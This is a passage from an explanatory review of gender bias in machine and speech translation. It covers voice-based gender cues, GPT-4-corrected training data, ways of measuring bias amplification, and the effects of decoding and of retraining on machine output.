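The Transformer's use of the voice resembles the use of pronouns in text translation. The researchers covered different parts of the recording's spectrogram, a chart of the sound's strength at each frequency over time, and measured how each change affected the choice between the two forms. When they then covered the most influential 1% to 20%, the output switched gender in 37% to 47% of cases.

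In those cases, the most influential word was "I" 36% to 46% of the time. Counting similar words such as "my" or "I'm" raises this to 43% to 54%. "I" has no gender in writing, but in a recording it carries the speaker's voice, and it refers to the person *diventata* describes. The system seems to get the speaker's gender from "I" much as a text system gets a doctor's gender from "she". For the Conformer, "I" and similar words were the most influential in only 15% to 20% of the cases that switched.

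The strongest influence came from frequencies around the first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract. These frequencies are higher than the pitch of the voice, which earlier work had assumed would matter most. Formants distinguish vowels and also tend to differ between men and women. Changing the pitch of training recordings may therefore not be enough to make up for missing women's voices.

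Covering parts of the audio changed the Transformer's feminine words 52% to 67% of the time, but its masculine words only 19% to 25%. Masculine forms mostly stayed the same without the cue, as they did when Manna and colleagues switched off parts of text models. For most words, though, covering even a fifth of the influential sound changed nothing, so the method doesn't explain the gender of every word.

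### Newer systems that lose the speaker's voice

Many newer systems connect a pre-trained speech model to a text translation model through an adapter, which shortens the speech model's output and converts it into the kind of input the text model takes. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* compares two such systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, with the same Transformer as above.

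The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to guess whether a speaker uses "he" or "she" from each system's internal representation of the audio. A score of about 50 is what guessing would achieve. They also measured gender accuracy and overall translation quality on MuST-SHE sentences in which the voice is the only cue. Quality is the COMET score, from a learned metric that compares the output with a reference. These are averages for Spanish, French and Italian:

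| | Transformer | ZeroSwot | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 94.6 | 61.4 | 54.0 |
| Accuracy, feminine words | 78.5% | 50.7% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy, masculine words | 92.3% | 74.9% | 90.3% |
| Quality, women's speech | 74.5 | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| Quality, men's speech | 75.1 | 83.5 | 81.2 |

The adapters removed much of the information. Before the adapter, the probe scored 89.6 on ZeroSwot, almost as high as on the Transformer, and 68.5 on SeamlessM4T. A plausible reason is that an adapter that learns to make speech resemble text for a text model tends to lose what a transcript would leave out. The researchers do not establish which features of the adapters or their training are responsible.

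Across the three systems and three languages, the probe score predicted gender accuracy almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). That is only nine data points, and the systems also learned from different data, so the result can't establish that the lost information caused the errors. But it suggests that balancing the recordings with more women's voices won't help a system choose between *nato* and *nata* if the system discards the speaker's gender before it starts to translate.

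The last two rows relate to the other possible harm, that systems translate women's speech worse in general. Quality differed by less than two points between men's and women's speech, and ZeroSwot scored slightly higher for women. Men and women said different things in these talks, so such small differences may mean nothing. SeamlessM4T scored only 1.7 points lower for women, even though it got the gender wrong for six in seven of the feminine words it produced. As with BLEU, a developer who looked only at overall quality would hardly notice this problem, and would prefer both newer systems to the Transformer.

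### Correcting the translations

Developers often lack human translations for large collections of speech, so they transcribe the recordings and translate the transcripts by machine. The text translation system doesn't receive the speaker's voice and tends to use masculine forms. The speech translation system is then trained on pairs in which women say "I am a teacher" and the Spanish translation is the masculine *soy profesor*.

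Gaido and colleagues used a related method in 2020. They first trained a speech system to imitate the word probabilities of a text translation system that got only 16% of feminine words about the speaker right. After this training, the speech system got 21% right in Italian and 27% in French. Further training on the reference translations alone raised these figures to 34% and 32%. An earlier system that Bentivogli and colleagues trained without imitation got about 50% right in Italian, although its overall quality was lower.

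The Microsoft system had the same problem on a much larger scale. It had about 75,000 hours of speech with machine-translated Spanish and Italian. Among the recordings with a gender label, 68.2% were by men. Bansal and colleagues did not retrain it from scratch. They corrected a sample of the translations and trained the finished system further:

1. They kept recordings with a gender label and a first-person word such as "I" or "my" in the English transcript. About a fifth of all the data had such a word.
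2. They drew 2 million of these, with equal numbers from men and women.
3. They had GPT-4 rewrite each translation to fit the speaker's gender, with as few changes as possible and without touching words about other people.
4. They mixed in some recordings without first-person words, to preserve general translation quality.
5. They added a second training goal, in which the system also had to predict the speaker's gender from its internal representation of the audio.

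GPT-4 gave the speaker the right gender 93% to 94% of the time on a development set. These are the results on MuST-SHE, for words whose gender depends on the speaker:

| | Feminine, before | Feminine, after | Masculine, before | Masculine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.1% | 87.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Italian | 8.8% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 96.1% |

Two million recordings are about 2% of the original data. As with the few hundred handmade sentences in text translation, a small set had a large effect because the system trained on it last and its examples showed exactly when to use each form. Masculine accuracy fell by less than two points. BLEU rose by 2.5 to 4 points on women's speech and fell by less than one point on men's. Accuracy also rose slightly when the words themselves indicated the gender.

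However, the experiment changed the translations, the share of women, and the training goal at the same time. Equal shares alone are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because the original data already had tens of millions of recordings by women, and raising their share from a third to a half would not by itself supply the missing feminine forms. The extra training goal helped less in the final mix than in a mix with more uncorrected recordings. The corrected translations are therefore the most likely explanation. To confirm this, the researchers would need to train the same system on the same 2 million recordings with the original translations.

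### The objection to using the voice

A system can score higher on all these accuracy measures by guessing a speaker's gender from sound, but several of the researchers who report them don't recommend building systems that way. Gaido and colleagues warn that a voice can be a misleading cue to gender. A transgender woman with a low voice might get *sono nato* from a system that uses *sono nata* for most other women. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* adds that inferring gender from the voice risks equating gender with sex and treating it as a biological fact. Non-binary speakers get a wrong translation whichever of the two forms the system picks.

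MuST-SHE, the standard test, includes very few speakers whose voices would mislead a system about their gender, so it can't measure how often systems misgender such people. A system that relies more heavily on the voice will therefore almost always score better on the test, even if it misgenders more of them.

A masculine default is also wrong for nearly all women, including transgender women, and for non-binary speakers who don't want masculine forms. Systems can instead let speakers choose, or use neutral wording where the language offers it.

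Gaido and colleagues tested whether a stated gender can override the voice by tagging each recording with the opposite gender. In Italian, the tag usually failed to override the voice when one model handled all speakers. Accuracy was 46% for men's voices with a feminine tag and 38% for women's voices with a masculine one. Using a separate model for each gender raised these figures to 65% and 94%. The researchers conclude that the separate models rely only on the stated gender. However, the feminine model scored 80% on women's voices and 65% on men's, so either the voice still had some influence or the men's sentences were harder to put into the feminine.

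Later work made a single model follow the gender tag more reliably. *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* (2023) reports that a model trained with tags from the start, instead of having them added to a finished system, matched or beat separate models. The largest gain, 12.9 points, was for men's voices with a feminine tag.

Bansal and colleagues built a version of their system with masculine, feminine and automatic settings. To train it, they also had GPT-4 write feminine translations for men's recordings and masculine ones for women's, so that the first two settings would work for any voice. These two settings let speakers whose voices would mislead the system choose the form themselves, and they produced the requested gender 88% to 90% of the time across all speakers. But the automatic setting, which relies on the voice, got about 81% of feminine words right,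 4 to 6 percentage points less than the version without settings.

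## Do translation systems exaggerate the imbalance in their data?

At least one public translation system exaggerates the imbalance in its training data. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022), in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*, had the system translate sentences from that data. For 85 of 88 pairs of English and Spanish job titles, the majority gender was more common in the translations than in the data, though usually by no more than about five percentage points. Several other studies that use the word "amplification" measured something else, such as the accuracy gap between men and women or the distance between a system's output and employment statistics.

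### A formula for amplification

The standard formula comes from research on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that label what people in a picture are doing. For each activity they calculated a bias score:

*b*(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking / images of women or men cooking

They calculated it once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new images. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions, so the model amplified the skew by 18 points. To get one figure for a model, they took this difference for the majority gender of each activity and averaged the results:

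mean amplification = average of (*b* in the output − *b* in the training data)

The mean increase in skew was 5 points across 212 activities. Fewer than half became more skewed, but some changed a great deal. "Serving," for example, went from 60% women to 88%.

For translation, job titles replace activities and sentences replace images. The formula assumes that the test has the same mix of men and women as the training data, which isn't true of WinoMT, so a system can have a large gender gap without any amplification. Suppose 90% of the job titles in a system's training data are masculine, and 75% of those in its WinoMT output are. The output is less skewed than the data, but the system is still translating many women as men, because about half the people in WinoMT are women.

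Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in the formula. One is that it counts only the groups that an activity is associated with, so it can miss changes in the others, especially when there are more than two groups. Another is that it treats an activity or object as male whenever men outnumber women in it, even if men outnumber women in the data overall. In one image collection, men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens but 71% of people overall, so ovens were associated with women. Their own measure compares each group's share for an activity or object with that group's share overall.

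This can reverse the conclusion about a translation system. In a corpus with ten masculine job titles for every feminine one, a title that is masculine 80% of the time leans feminine relative to the corpus as a whole. If the system makes that title masculine 90% of the time, the formula from Zhao and colleagues gives 10 points of amplification, while the newer measure gives a reduction of 10 points. The newer measure counts a general masculine default as amplification for some jobs and reduction for others, so the default can partly cancel out in the average.

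The remaining fault is that the formula merges two effects. A job can influence the gender a model assigns, and a gender can influence the job. In translation, the first would be writing the masculine *médico* for a woman because she is a physician, and the second would be giving a woman a less senior job title than the source does. Wang and Russakovsky measure them separately:

- job to gender: share of masculine forms among translations of a job, in the output minus in the reference data
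- gender to job: share of a job among references to men, in the output minus in the reference data

The translation studies below all concern the first effect.

### The choice of reference point

Whether a model amplifies bias depends on what its output is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky showed this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, by testing which pronouns it paired with which occupations. They compared the same output with three different reference points:

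| Reference point | Job-to-gender amplification |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 |
| US employment figures | −0.125 |

FitBERT amplifies bias according to the first comparison but not the third. According to the second, which is the only one that concerns the data the model learned from, it may amplify bias slightly.

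Prates, Avelar and Lamb used Google Translate to translate sentences of the form "[pronoun] is a [job]" into English from 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns, and compared the results with US labour statistics. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, describe that study and point out a flaw in the comparison. A translator that gives one answer per sentence can't reproduce the share of women in a job that is 60% women, because it has to choose "he" or "she" every time.

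Farkas and Németh therefore compared Google Translate with an "optimal" translator that always uses the pronoun of the majority. They gave each translation error points equal to the percentage of workers it leaves out, and defined bias as

*B* = (*E*ₜ − *E*ₒ) / *E*ₒ

where *E*ₜ is the translator's error and *E*ₒ is the optimal one. In Hungary 73% of statisticians are women, so "she" has an error of 27 and "he" an error of 73. Google Translate wrote "he", which gives *B* = (73 − 27)/27 = 1.7.

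Researchers translated 742 Hungarian job titles in April 2020. They also surveyed 1,000 Hungarian adults on how masculine or feminine 100 of the jobs seemed.

| Compared with | Wrong pronoun | "He" for jobs on the feminine side | "She" for jobs on the masculine side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian employment | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US employment | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian public perception | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

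Google Translate was closest to public perception. The smaller number of jobs in the survey doesn't fully explain this, since the error rate against Hungarian employment was 30% in that comparison. Translation systems learn from what people write, which may reflect their impressions of jobs more than the actual numbers of workers.

Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the "optimal" translator amplifies the imbalance, because it writes "she" 100% of the time for a job that is 60% women. Farkas and Németh define machine bias as an amplification of segregation in the job market, but their score is zero in this case because it counts only jobs where the translator goes against the majority gender.

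Neither of these studies can show that Google Translate exaggerated the imbalance in its training data, because both compared its translations with employment figures, not with that data. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada object to the study by Prates and colleagues on the grounds that a corpus may contain decades-old texts, many of which use the masculine for everyone. A system could reproduce such a corpus exactly and still look far more masculine than the current workforce. The same objection applies to the Basque tests by Murillo and colleagues, which used local employment figures.

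Finding that translation systems don't amplify the imbalance would not be reassuring either. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing amplification reduces a model's bias only to the level already in its training data.

### Picking the likeliest word

A translation system can exaggerate the imbalance in its data even if it has learned the proportions perfectly. Suppose 70% of the people in ambiguous sentences are men, and the training translations reflect this. The system learns to give the masculine form a probability of 70% in every such sentence. But if it always writes the most likely word, it uses the masculine form 100% of the time, which exaggerates the imbalance by 30 percentage points.

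The alternative is sampling, in which the system draws each word at random according to its probability. Sampling would reproduce the 70/30 split and remove the amplification, but it would not make the translations more accurate:

| Per 100 sentences (70 men, 30 women) | Masculine output | Men right | Women right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
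| Sampling | 70 | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| A clear cue in every sentence, always followed | 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Sampling gives 9 women the correct gender by chance and 21 men the wrong one. Only a usable gender cue removes both the amplification and the errors. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a perfectly accurate model has no amplification.

In real text, only some sentences contain a cue to gender. Suppose *m* is the masculine share in the data and *u* is the share of sentences about women that have no usable cue. A system that writes the masculine whenever it has no cue, and makes no other mistakes, will write the masculine in *m* + (1 − *m*)*u* of cases. If *m* is 70% and *u* is 50%, the system will write the masculine 85% of the time. How much a system amplifies the imbalance therefore depends on how often the cue is missing or the system fails to use it.

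Many systems let the developer choose a setting, called the temperature, between the two extremes. The system raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 it samples from the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest word. When Rescigno and colleagues ran TowerInstruct on sentences from talks, they set the temperature to 0.2 to get consistent translations. At that setting, a 70% preference between two words becomes odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is nearly 99%. The strong masculine default they measured therefore comes from both the model and the setting.

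The probabilities a system learns may also differ from the proportions in its training data, even before it picks a word. Of the two speech translation designs described earlier, the Transformer had a masculine preference of 74–81% without audio, compared with a masculine share of 68–71% in its training data. The Conformer's preference was lower than the share in the data.

#### Search and pronouns

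Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and extends the most probable ones. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling on German news text translated into English. Sampling produced 35% of the instances of "she" in the reference translations and 33% of the instances of "her", while beam search produced 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced feminine pronouns with masculine ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

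This comparison exaggerates the effect of search. Roberts and colleagues wanted both sets of translations to have the same BLEU score, 16.2, so they sampled from a fully trained system but ran beam search on one trained on only a third of a single pass through the data. Savoldi and colleagues found that speech translation systems learn feminine forms later than masculine ones. If text systems do the same, much of the difference could come from the beam search system's shorter training.

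A second experiment avoids this problem by using fully trained systems throughout. When Roberts and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 and then switched to beam search, the share of the more common gender's pronouns rose. That gender was masculine for translation from German and French into English, but feminine from English into German, because *sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you" and so appears more often than *er* ("he"). The search seems to favour whichever word is more frequent. This is evidence of amplification, although a count of *sie* is a poor measure of how often the translations refer to women.

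Sampling isn't a practical solution, because beam search raised the fully trained system's BLEU score by 14 points.

Search has a similar effect on grammar. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found that beam search kept the structure of the source sentence more often than sampling did, even where the system's learned probabilities resembled human translation. This tendency was strongest for structures that translators keep about half the time. If gender behaves the same way, job titles with a fairly even gender split would change the most, since a small majority is enough to decide every ambiguous case.

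### Comparing output with training data

Ondoño-Soler and Forcada made the most direct test of amplification in translation. They used the English–Spanish version of OpusMT, whose training corpus of 154 million sentence pairs is public. For each of 88 pairs of job titles, such as "teacher" and *maestro/maestra*, they collected 300 to 1,000 sentence pairs from that corpus. They had the system translate the English sentences, then compared the gender of the job titles in its translations with the gender in the original Spanish.

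In the corpus, all but two of the 88 pairs were mostly masculine. The table includes six of the pairs with the largest shifts towards the masculine, one exception, and "nurse":

| Job title | Feminine share in training data | Feminine share in output |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (*maestra*) | 11% | 5% |
| Bartender (*camarera*) | 12% | 3% |
| Cook (*cocinera*) | 21% | 14% |
| Curator (*curadora*) | 24% | 17% |
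| Choreographer (*coreógrafa*) | 27% | 21% |
| Dancer (*bailarina*) | 38% | 31% |
| Hairdresser (*peluquera*) | 29% | 31% |
| Nurse (*enfermera*) | 63% | 68% |

"Nurse" moved towards the feminine, so the system exaggerated each title's majority gender rather than always favouring men. But nearly all the titles were mostly masculine, so overall it replaced feminine forms with masculine ones.

The published table lists 16 of the 88 pairs, including all those with a large shift to the masculine. For the other 72, that shift was at most about five percentage points. Small shifts can still matter for rare forms, since a fall from 4% to 2% halves the feminine share. A few of the largest shifts in the table are unreliable. For example, the share of the feminine form *orientadora* ("counselor") fell from 20% to zero, but the system used the word in either gender only four times because it mostly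 used other translations.

These sentences were in the system's training data, which should have made it easier to reproduce the right gender. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada therefore expect more distortion on new text. However, they tested only one system and one language pair.

They also looked at how often the source sentence lacks a gender cue. They took 49 sentence pairs from the corpus, switched the gender of the Spanish job title, and asked 16 translators and translation graduates whether the result could be correct in some context. At least half of the translators accepted 39 of the 49 altered sentences, and all 16 accepted 6 of them. One accepted change replaced the masculine with *las científicas* (women scientists) in a sentence about rising sea levels. The translators often disagreed, so the share of sentences without a cue is uncertain, but it seems large enough to explain much of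 the amplification.

#### Frequent forms gain and rare ones fade

Translation systems also exaggerate imbalances in word frequency more generally. In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) trained systems on debates from the European Parliament and compared how often words appeared in the human translations and in the systems' output. Overall, frequent words were even more frequent in the output, and many rare words were missing. For example, human translators used at least six Spanish words for "picture", including *imagen*, *foto* and *visión*. The systems used *imagen* even more often than the translators did and never used the rarest alternatives.

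The researchers suggested that this might also explain the overuse of masculine forms, but they didn't count gender. Their neural systems also worked with whole words, which makes rare words harder to produce than in a normal system.

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, repeated the comparison with systems that split words into pieces. They again had the systems translate the training sentences, and all nine of their measures showed less variety in the output than in the human translations. One of their illustrations is the French word for "president":

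| | Masculine *président* | Feminine *présidente* | Masculine per feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 93,774 | 1,490 | 63 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 151 |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 496 | 200 |
| LSTM | 95,272 | 291 | 327 |

The Transformer, the most modern of these designs, lost the least, but more than half of the feminine forms still disappeared. This amplifies a skew in the training data, though for only one word. Some of the missing forms may reflect harmless rewording rather than a change of gender.

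The example also shows a weakness of measuring amplification in percentage points. The masculine share rose from 98.4% to 99.3% in the Transformer's output, an amplification of only 0.9 points. When a form is already rare, a system can drop most of its occurrences with little effect on the score, so the ratio is more informative.

### Larger gaps from the same data

Other researchers have found that changing how a system works can widen the gender gap. They didn't compare the output with the skew in the corpus, so their results don't measure amplification in the strict sense.

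In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make translation faster: narrower searches, fewer layers in the part of the network that writes the translation, lower numerical precision, and a simplified form of attention that averages the words already written. Their test sentences, such as "That physician is a funny lady!", make the person's gender clear, but all four commercial systems they tried on this one made the physician a man in Spanish.

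The table gives BLEU on general news text and the percentage of job titles with the correct gender. "Fastest" combines several methods and takes about 80% less time.

| System | BLEU | Women, mostly male jobs | Women, mostly female jobs | Men, mostly male jobs | Men, mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, standard | 27.2 | 31.6 | 57.5 | 74.2 | 52.3 |
| German, simplified attention | 27.1 | 23.9 | 58.0 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
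| German, fastest | 24.7 | 14.8 | 46.3 | 70.3 | 36.7 |
| Spanish, standard | 33.2 | 41.7 | 69.4 | 88.2 | 48.1 |
| Spanish, fastest | 31.1 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 82.3 | 43.4 |

With simplified attention, the German system lost only 0.1 points of BLEU, but its accuracy for women in mostly male jobs fell by almost 8 points.

Weighting the groups by their number of sentences gives an overall accuracy for each gender. In German, accuracy fell from 42% to 27% for women and from 66% to 57% for men, so the gap grew from 24 to 30 points. In Spanish, the gap grew from 20 to 26 points. All the systems for each language used the same training data, so the wider gap must come from the speed-ups. Some of the lost accuracy may not involve gender, because the score also drops when a system mistranslates the job itself.

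Limiting the search to the most likely word at each step narrowed the gap between men and women from 20 to 19 points in Spanish but widened it from 24 to 28 in German. The gap between people who fit the stereotype for their job and people who don't narrowed by about 2 points in both languages.

#### More context, and sometimes a stronger default

Since missing cues cause much of the problem, giving a system more text should help. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2024) compared systems that read one sentence with systems that also read the sentence before it. It tested both kinds on passages where the context shows the person's gender, and recorded how often each system gave the correct translation a higher probability than the same translation with the gender switched.

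| | One sentence | With the previous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| German, men | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| German, women | 16.4% | 47.1% |
| French, men | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| French, women | 14.2% | 42.1% |

Accuracy for women roughly tripled, but the gain was larger in jobs that people associate with women. In German, accuracy rose from 17% to 56% in those jobs and from 18% to 40% in stereotypically male ones. Context reduced the gap between men and women but created a gap between women whose jobs fit the stereotype and women whose jobs don't. Gete and Etchegoyhen describe this as maintaining or amplifying bias, though they compared the two systems with each other and not with the job titles in the training data.

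The German systems with context also had extra training on TED talks, which may account for some of the improvement. The French systems used the talks both with and without context and improved by almost as much, so context probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Adding context that has no gender cue can strengthen a system's preference for the masculine. In a test on translating Basque parliamentary speeches into Spanish, nothing in the Basque showed which gender the Spanish should have. Given one sentence at a time, the system preferred the masculine in 90% of cases. When it was also given the previous sentence, which had no gender cue either, the figure rose to 98%. When the researchers replaced the previous sentences with unrelated ones from TED talks, the figure was 88%.

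Gete and Etchegoyhen suggest that the extra sentence marked the text as political, a domain where masculine forms are especially common. The system might then have been following the ratio for political text more closely instead of exaggerating the imbalance. This can't be checked without a count of masculine and feminine forms in the political part of the training data.

### When translations become training data

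If systems exaggerate the skew in their data and their translations end up in the next system's data, translations could become more masculine with each generation of systems. Researchers have measured only some of the steps in this feedback loop for gender.

The tests on OpusMT support the first link, that output can be more skewed than the training data. There is also evidence that machine translations get into training data. In the OpusMT corpus, Ondoño-Soler and Forcada noticed many versions of a Spanish advertisement for defamation lawyers, written for different companies and regions, that seemed to be machine-translated. Some developers add machine translations deliberately, as Bansal and colleagues' speech data show. None of these studies estimates how much of the web is machine-translated, so the size of this link is unclear. Quality filters could strengthen the link if they favour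 masculine translations, as one metric did in Italian.

The next step in the argument is that a system trained on such text learns a stronger masculine preference. The best evidence is an experiment by Saunders and Byrne, in which fine-tuning a system on its own translations led to a larger ΔG than fine-tuning it on the original translations of the same sentences. The experiment covered only one round of training.

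The last step in the argument is that the effect builds up over repeated rounds. This is still conjecture for gender in translation, because none of the experiments described here goes beyond a single round.

#### Back-translation and distillation

The risk depends on which side of the sentence pair the machine wrote. In back-translation, developers have a system translate human-written text from the target language into the source language. To train an English–French system, for example, they pair human-written French with machine-translated English. The new system still learns its French from text that people wrote, which has its original balance of masculine and feminine forms.

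In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested one round of training on machine-translated text. A Transformer translated the Spanish half of their corpus into English, using only about 40,600 different English words, compared with 113,700 in the original English. They then trained a new English–Spanish system on the machine-translated English. When it translated the training sentences, it used about 44,500 different Spanish words, almost as many as the 45,300 used by the system trained on the original English. Its BLEU score was also nearly the same. The less varied English therefore had little effect on the Spanish output, but the experiment didn't look at gender.

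Back-translation could still weaken gender cues. The French–English system that Wisniewski and colleagues tested wrote "her" for only about a third of women. If a developer used its output as training data, many French sentences about women would be paired with English sentences containing "his", and the new system could learn to rely less on the pronoun. This is an inference from the tested system's behavior, and none of these studies tested it.

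In distillation, a developer trains a small or fast system to imitate a larger one, so the larger system influences the target side of the training data. If the small system learns from finished translations, its training data contains only the forms the larger system chose. A masculine form that the larger system gave a 70% probability can then appear 100% of the time. If the small system instead imitates the larger system's word probabilities, it can in principle learn the 70%. This does not help if the probabilities are wrong, as in the speech experiment by Gaido and colleagues, where the larger system had no access to the speaker's voice.

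#### Would the loop keep getting worse?

A simple calculation suggests that the feminine share of the training data might stop falling after one round. Suppose 30% of the people in the source texts are women, and a system translates half of these women as men. Its output is then 15% feminine. If half of the next system's training data is this output and half is human translation that is 30% feminine, the new data are 22.5% feminine. If the new system also translates half of the women as men, its output is again 15% feminine, and the data stay at 22.5% in later rounds.

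The loop increases the imbalance further only if the more skewed data make the new system translate more women as men than the old one did. In the formula for combining a prior with a cue, the odds against the feminine have risen from 2.3 (70/30) to 3.4 (77.5/22.5). A feminine cue with a strength between those two numbers was enough for the old system to choose the feminine, but is not enough for the new one. If most sentences have either a conclusive cue or none, few fall in that range and the imbalance nearly stops growing.

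Retraining experiments by Choubey and colleagues suggest that this varies by system. Adding masculine sentences hardly affected accuracy for women in German but lowered it in French and Italian, so the German system would be more resistant to this drift.

Wrong translations in the training data can also teach a system to ignore gender cues. Picking the most likely word gives some protection against this. If a quarter of the training sentences with "she" have a masculine translation, a system that learned this exactly would give the feminine a 75% probability after "she", and so would write it every time. But once most translations for a given cue are wrong, the errors become self-reinforcing. This may already be true for some jobs, since several systems translate most women in stereotypically male jobs as men.

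Machine translations in the training data can also narrow the gap if developers first filter them for gender, as Choubey and colleagues did with the sentences about women they added.
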